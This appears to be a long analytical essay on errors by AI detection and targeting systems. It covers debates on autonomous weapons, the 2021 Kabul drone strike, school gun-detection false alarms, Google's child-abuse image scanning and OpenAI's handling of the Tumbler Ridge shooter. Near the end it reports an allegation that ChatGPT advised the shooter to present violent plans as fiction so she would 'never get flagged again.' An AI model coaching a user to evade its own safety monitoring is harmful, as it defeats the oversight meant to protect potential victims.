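| Check | What the governor must already know |
|---|---|
| Is this a lawful target? | Whether the person is a combatant, and how reliable that label is |
| Has he surrendered, or is he too badly wounded to fight? | What his posture and movements mean |
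| Would the attack hit a protected place? | Which buildings are hospitals, schools or places of worship |
| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | How many civilians are nearby, and how much the target matters |

The governor therefore works at the last of the five steps in the first section, where a system applies a principle to a description. If the perception system labels a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the governor will apply the laws of war correctly to that description and so treat a civilian as a combatant.

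Arkin lists the recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he adds the recognition of people who are *hors de combat*. In a 2017 chapter published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, he thought such ethical software was probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle.

### Why appearance is not enough

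In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that better object recognition would be enough for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. Distinguishing an assault rifle from a folded umbrella is hard enough, but he points out that correctly identifying the rifle doesn't show whether the person carrying it is a combatant, since in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour.

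| What a sensor records | Lawful target | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a rifle | A fighter on his way to an attack | A civilian who carries a gun by custom |
| A soldier lying still | A soldier waiting in ambush | A soldier too badly wounded to fight |
| A foreign warship | An enemy ship on patrol | A neutral ship passing through with permission |
| A damaged warship | A ship that can still fire | A ship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat |
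| People on a tank | Its crew | Children playing on a decommissioned tank |

People can often tell whether someone is a civilian, a surrendering soldier or a combatant from the setting and from what they know about how others behave. Analysts studying satellite images of El Fasher also needed videos and witness accounts to tell whether the dead had been soldiers or civilians.

Most of the missing information is factual. Someone who followed the man with the rifle for long enough might find out whether he is on his way to an attack. But two officers who agree on every fact can still disagree about proportionality, such as how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a bridge. Arkin's governor doesn't have to decide this because people enter the target's importance and the acceptable harm beforehand.

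Arkin replies that robots need only as much of human moral judgement as a narrow task requires, an idea he calls "bounded morality". Base rates help explain why this is a good reply. Suppose a system recognises 95% of military targets and wrongly labels 5% of civilian ones as military. In a city district where 1 adult in 100 is a fighter, only 16% of the people it labelled as fighters would be fighters. In a stretch of ocean where 90% of the submarines are hostile, more than 99% of those it labelled as hostile would be hostile.

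Sparrow accepts much of this. He thinks machines can already tell military from civilian objects reliably in a few settings, such as air combat and anti-submarine warfare, and that within a limited area they might do better than people. However, he thinks surrender and injury remain hard to recognise in those settings. An army could give its vehicles "surrender beacons", but a beacon doesn't help a soldier who is unconscious, or a crew whose beacon was destroyed along with their guns.

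Arkin (2015) proposes keeping autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgencies, where fighters live among civilians, and using them alongside soldiers. His suggested missions include guarding the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, countering snipers and clearing rooms. Guarding the zone fits his principle well because hardly any civilians should be there, but clearing rooms fits it badly because a family may be hiding inside.

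Another proposal is to have the robot contact a person whenever its judgement is uncertain. Sparrow objects that this would give up the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, and that a machine that can't be trusted to make a moral judgement can't be trusted to detect when its judgement is unreliable. The second objection seems too strong. A nurse may recognise that a rash is unusual without being able to diagnose it, and software can sometimes detect that an image is unlike anything in its training data. But this kind of check can miss some of the most dangerous mistakes, because those cases look ordinary to the person or software judging them.

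### The Kabul drone strike

People made one such mistake in Afghanistan in 2021. On 26 August, as American forces were evacuating Kabul, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State group killed 13 American service members and roughly 170 Afghan civilians near the airport. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, American officials had intelligence that another attack was imminent and expected it to involve a white Toyota Corolla.

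On 29 August they followed one such car for about eight hours. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* quotes military documents in which analysts wrote that the driver "carefully loaded" a package into the boot. They judged from its size and his careful handling that it contained explosives. An American drone then fired a Hellfire missile at the car.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been running errands. The missile killed him and nine other civilians. Seven of them were children, the youngest a two-year-old named Hayat. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, lists three of Ahmadi's children among the dead.

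The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no crime, but the full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he reached that conclusion.

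The people responsible misread Ahmadi's errands as preparation for an attack, and they also failed to notice a child who was visible on video two minutes before the strike. The Washington Times (2021) reports Said's view that analysts could easily have missed the child. Software that checks every frame for people might well have spotted the child, so this part of the case supports Arkin. But the officers believed the car was about to blow up a crowd. Some of them might have judged one child's death proportionate to that threat, in which case noticing the child would not have saved anyone.

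Better cameras would probably have done little to prevent the first error, because the analysts could see the car, the man and the package but misjudged what he was doing. Said's team had the same data as the strike team, but weeks instead of hours to study it, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

A long period of surveillance can make this kind of error worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car has a 1% chance of carrying a bomb before anyone watches it. Analysts then see five ambiguous things, such as a stop at a suspicious building or the careful loading of a package. They treat each one as three times as likely if the driver is a bomber than if he isn't. This multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raises the probability to 71%. If each is really only 1.2 times as likely, the probability should be 2.5%.

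| Ambiguous observations | Analysts' estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5.9% |

The analysts become almost certain just because they keep watching. A computer would do the same if its programmers gave it the same wrong ratios, or if it learned them from analysts' past judgements. It might learn better ratios from cases where investigators later identified the driver, but armies often don't know who the driver was even after a strike.

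The case is mixed evidence for Arkin's other claims. It supports his point about scenario fulfilment, which is much the same as confirmation bias. Hina Shamsi, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer for the families, said that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". A program could be built to list separately everything that didn't fit the theory, which people under pressure rarely do.

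His argument about self-defence would not have helped, because nobody operating the drone was in danger. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, said they had acted "in the profound belief" that the group was about to attack the airport, according to *Pentagon acknowledges Aug 29 drone strike in Afghanistan was a tragic mistake* (2021). Even an expendable machine may have to decide quickly when people's lives are at risk. A ground robot that could be risked to stop the car and look in the boot would have been far more useful than another drone overhead.

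A recording doesn't guarantee an honest report either. Central Command knew within hours that it might have killed civilians, but McKenzie did not publicly admit the mistake until 17 September. The military released 66 redacted pages of its first investigation only after the New York Times sued, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, since the threat was high and time was short. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account still raises serious questions about the methods behind the whole programme. That seems right, because although the time pressure was unusual, many drone strikes depend on inferring a stranger's intentions from how he drives and what he carries. Reporters can also rarely interview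 a victim's colleagues and family within days, as they did here, so similar errors in remote areas could easily have gone undiscovered.

### How well does software recognise targets?

The few public accuracy figures are for recognising objects, which is easier than recognising a person's legal status. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on tests of Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to find possible targets in images and other data. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Vision software has improved since, so a current version may do much better. But bad weather is common in war, and an enemy will try to create conditions the software was not trained on.

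In 2021 an American general told the news site Defense One about an experimental Air Force program that had learned to find missiles from images taken at one angle. When the Air Force gave it images from a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. With a threshold of 85%, Arkin's governor would have accepted its labels. This example also supports Sparrow's doubts about a robot that asks for help when unsure, because a robot using this program would not have asked for help with these images.

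Armies already use AI to help people choose targets. In February 2025 the Associated Press described two mistakes that an Israeli intelligence officer said he had caught. In one, a system treated a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic as evidence against people in Gaza, when it was a list of about 1,000 pupils taking exams. In the other, software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip of a grenade launcher, and the person checking the translation at first missed the error.

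Both errors lay in how the systems linked information, not in what they detected. The first system had found a real document and real names but linked them incorrectly. Israel's military told the agency that AI makes its intelligence more accurate and that several people review each target. An officer noticed these two errors, which is some evidence that such review works. But the cases don't show how many errors went unnoticed, and the report depends on the officer's own account.

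There is also evidence that surveillance protects civilians. Israel's military has released footage of air strikes that it called off after children or other civilians came into view. The military chooses which recordings to publish, so the footage does not show how often this happens, but in those cases someone with a poorer view would probably have gone ahead with the strike.

Arkin suggests building this ability into the weapon itself, so that its software could block an attack. This is the most promising of his ideas, because software that can only block attacks cannot select a target. If it mistakes a soldier for a civilian, the soldier survives, and if it fails to detect a civilian, the outcome is no worse than it would have been without the software, provided the people in charge are as careful as before.

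An analyst who knows that a program is looking for children may look less hard himself. Suppose he notices 70% of the civilians near a target when working alone, and the program notices 70% of those he misses. Together they find 91%. If he comes to rely on the program and notices only 40%, they still find 82%, more than he found alone. The advantage would be smaller if both tended to miss the same people, such as those indoors.

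### Would perfect recognition be enough?

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) describes how the International Committee of the Red Cross divides objections to autonomous weapons into those based on the technology's limits, which better technology could resolve, and those that would apply however good the technology became.

Sparrow makes an objection of the second kind. He starts from an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, our actions towards another person must be aimed at him as a person and express an attitude he could recognise. On this view, a soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant also acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked. When a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to have decided whether this particular person should die.

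Sparrow recognizes that this argument is too hasty, because one could equally treat the robot as a tool of the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know whom the robot will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, or a soldier who lays a mine. If using those weapons is compatible with respect, it is hard to see why using a robot would not be.

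Sparrow relies on convention. Whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on what people take it to mean. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Surveys find that many people feel much the same about sending a robot to kill, and Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a treaty against autonomous weapons. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons would like.

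A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. If an army may send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending robots is consistent with respect. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* goes further, proposing that a weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it behaves as a responsible combatant would, attacking only when necessary, never targeting non-combatants and keeping other harm to them as low as possible. If that is right, the objection that autonomous weapons are disrespectful no longer applies once a machine can meet this standard.

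Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to defend the objection by basing it on a "martial contract" between human fighters, which they think using these weapons violates. This explains better than public opinion does why the weapons would wrong the soldier himself. But a soldier killed by a cruise missile might have a similar complaint, so the comparison with accepted weapons is still a problem for the objection.

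Arkin allows that someone could argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens clause, a provision of international law that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". But he thinks lawyers would first have to agree on what the phrase means, and he attributes much of the public's horror to films. People's reactions may also change if they learn that more civilians would die without these weapons.

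Sparrow argues that if robots killed two civilians for every ten combatants and soldiers killed three, the robots' lower rate would not justify those two deaths. Soldiers are free not to target civilians, so he thinks we can reasonably demand that they never do. He also rejects the argument that civilians might prefer robots, because an army that offers them a choice between two dangers has coerced them.

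Both points are right about whether an attack is justified, but they are less convincing about which weapon an army should use if it will attack anyway. We can demand that soldiers never deliberately kill civilians, but not that they never make mistakes, and a commander who sends frightened young men into a city knows that some will kill civilians by mistake. It still matters to a family in that city, who did not choose the war, whether two of their neighbours die or three.

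Neither Arkin nor Sparrow wants autonomous weapons used in a crowded city now. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, supports a moratorium until someone can show that the weapons are safe and effective, and a ban if they turn out not to reduce harm to civilians. If they did reduce it, Arkin thinks that armies might have a duty to use them, while Sparrow's argument would still support a ban. The respect that Sparrow wants to protect is owed mainly to enemy fighters, but in that case more civilians would die under a ban, and widely shared revulsion does not seem a strong enough reason to accept those deaths.

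## False alarms from cameras and photo scanning

Software that looks for dangers to children can raise a false alarm by misidentifying a harmless object or by flagging an image that was taken for a legitimate reason. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student with a bag of crisps, and armed police handcuffed him. In February 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a father had taken of his young son's genitals for a doctor. Google closed his account, and police investigated him before concluding that he had committed no crime.

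The school's system mistook an object for a gun, an error that a sharper camera might have prevented. Google's software correctly detected a naked child, but it could not determine that the father was getting him medical help, and a sharper camera would not have changed that.

### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Omnilert, which makes the school's system, runs its software on existing security cameras. Baltimore County's schools adopted it in 2023 and use it on more than 7,000 cameras. When the software detects a possible gun, it sends an alert to trained staff in the district's safety office. They either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it, after which nothing more is supposed to happen. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

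On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. Most of the timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. The details about Omnilert's own reviewers and the police dispatch come from that lawsuit, and no court has ruled on its claims.

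| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags Allen with 90% confidence, and Omnilert's reviewers approve the image |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers |
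| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The Baltimore Banner reported that Allen had by then finished the crisps and put the bag in his pocket. According to the lawsuit, officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. As they left, one officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem" (quoted from the complaint in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*). CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search, but the district and the students' lawyers place it before.

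The principal initially missed the reviewers' verdict. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that she opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector thought that zooming in could make someone overlook the cancellation text, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

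According to the lawsuit, she sent the school's police officer a screenshot, and he forwarded it. A screenshot of the boy would not have shown the people who received it that reviewers had cancelled the alert. Her own doubts also seem not to have reached the officers who arrived. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports that she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, yet those officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with one.

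Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department, and a police sergeant had helped to cancel it, so the police could have learned from their own colleagues that the alert had been canceled. But it was after school hours, so the school's officer called the precinct, and nobody there appears to have checked with those colleagues. The inspector also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

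### What the software got wrong

The inspector's report says that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way he was holding it. Both explanations mention his grip, so the software may have mistaken the item for a gun partly because of how he held it. Grip is a reasonable clue because a hand can hide much of a pistol, but people hold phones and snacks in much the same way.

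Allen is black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector found none, noting that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race. This is a weak argument, since software can make more mistakes about people with dark skin even when race isn't one of its inputs. A better test would compare false alarms for black and white students who held the same objects in the same light. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, and no test of the software could answer that.

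### How accurate are gun detectors?

Undark (2026) reports that hundreds of school buildings are thought to use AI weapons detection, though data are limited. Companies publish little about its accuracy, and no independent test appears to have measured how many guns these camera systems miss or how many harmless objects they flag.

The Maryland inspector found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County had required anyone to notify the police, which is the best official figure available. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit calls the other 99% false positives. That may overstate the error rate, because some alerts could show a real gun that poses no threat. The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023) reports that, according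 to Omnilert, the guns it had found for its customers included some that people had brought for show and tell. Still, if a real case means a threat that needs the police, the system's precision is below 1%. The software's 90% confidence that Allen had a gun was clearly not a 90% probability that he was dangerous.

Low precision is expected with such a low base rate, and it doesn't necessarily make a detector useless. If the district had 5,000 alerts over two years, its safety office would have had to check about seven a day, which is a modest amount of work if it finds even a few guns.

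It is unclear how many guns the system has found. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reports that staff had found three guns in the county's schools that year, before the first high school started using the system. The district says it has since shown a county councilman examples in which the system helped to prevent "bad outcomes", but its statement doesn't describe them. Omnilert said in 2023 that its product had led to one arrest and had never faced an active shooter. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a detection system in another district that identified six real firearms. Finding six guns could be well worth the trouble, but we would need to know how many false alarms that system also raised.

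The software did face a shooter in January 2025, at Antioch High School in Nashville, and did not detect his gun. He killed one student and then himself. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible to the cameras, so the software had not failed to recognise it. The distinction matters to engineers but does little for the students, because

recall = share of guns that a camera can see × share of visible guns that the software recognises.

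If cameras get a clear view of three guns in ten, even perfect software will miss the other seven. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, which reports on a survivor's lawsuit over the shooting, also quotes David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings. He says he has never seen one in which the problem was a lack of notification. An alert could still save lives if it came before the first shot, but after that people would often already know about the shooting.

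Walk-through scanners can find hidden weapons, but they also raise many false alarms. In Baltimore City, a separate school district, scanners made by Evolv process about 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for roughly 30% of them. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 756,000 over a 180-day school year. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that nearly all the alerts come from things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. A school official suggested that the scanners deter people from bringing weapons. That may be true, but the scanners would also have found few weapons if hardly anyone had planned to bring one in the first place.

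Evolv's scanners also miss weapons. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused the company of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons. CBS News' *AI security company made false claims about weapons-detection system* describes a case from the agency's complaint in which a knife got past the scanners at a New York school and a child was stabbed. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing.

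### The father's photographs

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, reported the Google case in August 2022, using only the father's first name, Mark. His son's penis was swollen and painful, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

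Two days after taking the pictures, Mark lost access to his Google account, including his email and years of photographs. Google was also his mobile phone company, so he lost his number too. He appealed and explained what the pictures were for, but Google rejected the appeal.

People at Google had looked at the pictures. A manager told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that they had also found a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video must have shown a private family moment.

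The San Francisco police obtained warrants for Mark's Google data and internet records, and the investigator decided that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Even after Mark sent Google the police report, the company refused to restore his account. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had gone through much the same thing.

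### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Companies search for child abuse images in two ways. Matching finds copies of pictures that someone has already confirmed as abuse. Classification estimates whether a picture that nobody has examined shows abuse.

Matching relies on a fingerprint, or hash, a string of numbers computed from a picture. PhotoDNA, a program that Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, works roughly as follows.

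1. The software converts the picture to black and white and resizes it to a standard size.
2. It divides the picture into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square.
3. It turns these measurements into a fingerprint, which stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture.
4. It compares the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, and reports a match if one of them is close enough.

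Matching will not flag a new photograph of a sick child unless its fingerprint happens to be close to one on the list. The people who compiled the list have already judged what each picture means, so the software doesn't have to. Their judgement also carries over well between settings, because a picture of a child being raped shows abuse whoever has a copy, although a detective may have a lawful reason to keep one.

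A classifier has no such judgement to rely on. Google introduced one in 2018 because matching cannot find new images, such as those of a child whose abuse began last week. The classifier learns from examples what abuse images tend to look like and gives each new picture a score. But a father and an abuser could take identical photographs, and no classifier could tell them apart from the pixels alone. The nurse's request and the doctor's appointment distinguished Mark's pictures from abuse images, but neither was visible in them. Someone could have confirmed both by calling the clinic.

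Matching avoids this problem only if the list is accurate. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed a medical photograph as abuse and added its fingerprint, matching would also wrongly flag every relative who had received a copy.

### How many reports are not criminal?

Farid, a developer of PhotoDNA, has estimated that it produces an accidental false match about once in 50 billion comparisons. In 2021 researchers showed that they could deliberately make two different pictures with the same fingerprint in NeuralHash, Apple's similar system. A company can easily catch such a false match by having someone compare the two pictures.

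Thorn, an American organisation, makes a classifier that detects new abuse images. The European Commission has cited Thorn's figure that when the classifier finds 80% of abuse images, 99.9% of the images it flags are abuse images. A company scanning family photographs should expect a lower percentage, because abuse images are far rarer among them than in a typical test set.

Police figures are more independent. American companies must report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to the police in the relevant country. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office has published its results for 2024, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained the Irish police's results for 2020.

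| Country and year | Reports from NCMEC | Confirmed as criminal or as abuse material | Police finding on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 (52%) | 99,375 (48%) not criminal under German law |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 852 (20%) | 471 (11%) not abuse material |

The reports behind these percentages combine matches, classifications and complaints from users, so the percentages don't measure the error rate of any one program. A picture can also be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, and a report may contain too little information for the police to decide. Companies could supply separate figures for matching and classification, which would be much more useful.

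The German figures also show a large benefit. More than 100,000 reports in one year concerned suspected crimes, many of which the police would probably not have learned about otherwise. NCMEC said that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, but this count needs to be read with more care because Hill reported that it included the sons of the two fathers.

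Software that searches pupils' accounts also raises false alarms in schools. Gaggle, one such program, raised more than 1,200 alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. Fortune (2025) reports that school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 about homework. Staff also called in students from a photography class because the software had supposedly detected nudity.

### The EU's rules on private messages

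European Union law normally forbids companies from scanning private messages without users' consent. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed email and messaging companies to search voluntarily for child abuse material, by matching or by classification. Lawmakers later extended it to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed a further extension to April 2028. Without an exemption, companies have no clear basis in EU law for this scanning.

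In 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. The European Parliament wanted to limit such orders to people or groups already under suspicion, and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that would drop compulsory scanning and make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament and the governments must agree on one text before a permanent law can pass.

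Allowing matching without classification would avoid most cases like Mark's, but companies would miss new abuse unless someone reported it. A compromise would allow classification only if a person checks each result and can obtain more information before anyone closes an account. None of the rules on messages would have covered Mark's photographs, because a private backup is not a message.

### Which remedies would have worked?

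Human review doesn't always catch false alarms, even for objects. In Baltimore County, three people reviewing an image recognised within two minutes that there was no gun, but Omnilert's reviewers had already approved the same image. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) reports that a middle school locked down even though reviewers at another company, ZeroEyes, were supposed to confirm each alert. Reviewers who see the same unclear picture as the software are likely to make some of the same errors.

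VOLT AI, a competitor, lets its reviewers replay the seconds before and after an alert. This should help, for example by showing that a boy was eating crisps just before the alert and so is probably not holding a pistol. Human verification did not prevent the incident at Kenwood, where reviewers had correctly judged the alert a false alarm. VOLT AI's chief executive still claimed that his system "would never do" what happened there, because a person verifies each alert (WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026)).

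Baltimore County needed a way to ensure that a cancelled alert stayed cancelled, and Omnilert now says that it must, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The inspector recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. Sending alerts to fewer people seems the most reliable of these, since a principal who never receives an unreviewed alert can't pass it on. Police dispatchers should also call the safety office before sending armed officers to an alert. The principal reported this alert 13 minutes after it was issued, so a one-minute call would have added little delay.

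An example with invented numbers shows how much the lost cancellation mattered. Suppose 1% of alerts show a real threat, and reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of those and correctly cancel 99% of the rest. The chance that a cancelled alert is real is then about 1 in 2,000. If sending armed police to a harmless student does a fiftieth as much harm as ignoring a gunman, sending them is justified only when the chance of a real threat is above about 2%, which is roughly 40 times higher. If any doubt remained, it would have been better for someone to walk over and look at the boys from a safe distance.

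Human review failed Mark because reviewers could not tell from his pictures alone why he had taken them. Google needed to ask him for context, but an abuser could also claim that a doctor wanted the pictures, and asking would warn him to destroy evidence. Asking for something Google could check, such as confirmation from the clinic, would therefore help more. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse as soon as reasonably possible, which limits how long they can wait for an answer. Google could still have sent the police Mark's explanation and the clinic's confirmation in a later update.

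Google could have spared Mark most of the harm by reporting the pictures and blocking him from sharing them, while leaving his email and phone working. Closing his whole account did little more to protect the boy once the police had the evidence, and it stopped the investigator from reaching Mark, who could have explained the pictures. A company may have good reason to close the account of someone who sends abuse images to others, but nothing in Hill's reporting suggests that Mark did this.

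An appeal is most useful when the harm can be undone. Google could have restored Mark's account at any time, and the police finding that he had committed no crime was about the best new evidence he could offer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account. Online platforms must also offer a complaints procedure that doesn't rely on software alone. Private cloud storage generally doesn't count as an online platform, so a European in Mark's position might be given reasons but have no right to that kind of appeal.

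An appeal would have come too late for Allen and his friends, who learned about the alert only after police had searched them. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where officers detained him. The students are asking the court for damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

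## Conversations read by machines, and when to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an educational assistant, and shot herself. Another 27 people were injured. Eight months earlier, software at OpenAI had flagged her conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, and staff had banned her account without telling the police.

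The systems in Baltimore County and at Google flagged innocent people. At Tumbler Ridge, the software flagged the right person, but people then misjudged how seriously to take what she had typed.

### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether its owner had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

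Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria. Reviewers now look for an imminent and credible risk, and they can refer someone even if that person has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

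She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the attack. She did not mention any review of the accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence. Such a review would have taken fairly little work, because staff had already read those accounts, and it might have led OpenAI to report the attacker in time.

Both versions of the rule use the word "imminent", which fits this kind of crime badly. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, and even someone who knew the date would have hesitated to call it imminent. Since OpenAI says it would now refer the account, its reviewers presumably read the word more loosely than most people would.

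### What the lawsuits allege

By November, victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia had filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. No court has ruled on the claims. The table draws on Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

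| Claim in the lawsuits | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Two employees who reviewed the account found the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities | The company concluded that the case fell short of its threshold |
| Leaders vetoed the recommendation, and the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Lehane had no part in the original decision |
| The company put its reputation ahead of the danger | It is "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions don't prioritise safety |
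| ChatGPT is a defective product | It is an online service, and the First Amendment protects its conversations |

If the first claim is true, people at OpenAI recognised the danger and others overruled them, whereas if OpenAI's account is right, its reviewers misjudged the conversations. Altman has publicly apologised for the failure to alert the police, but his apology doesn't establish which of these happened.

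According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones found that the shooter had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall on her banned account. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction and avoid real places so that she would "never get flagged again".

OpenAI points out that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, which helps explain why nobody could have warned it. But police could have visited her about the mall without knowing about the school. OpenAI also notes that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. This is weak evidence in either direction, because a person may type less after giving up a plan or after finishing it.

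Much of the legal argument concerns a duty courts have placed on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The husband of one of the Tumbler Ridge victims argued in October that OpenAI had a similar duty. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's response that courts should not hold it to the standard for psychotherapists.

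OpenAI has no therapist's licence, as it says, but people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, which is part of the reason for the therapist's duty. The better argument for treating OpenAI differently from a therapist is that a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, while OpenAI's reviewers have only what a stranger typed.

OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, arguing that they involve the local police, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Although this argument is about where to hold a trial, it is also a reminder that a referral would only have started a process, and whether it saved anyone would have depended on what the police did next.

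On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) adds that she set 8 December for filing the unredacted complaints, and that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal data in its answers. The judge planned a hearing on 17 December on the motion to move the cases.

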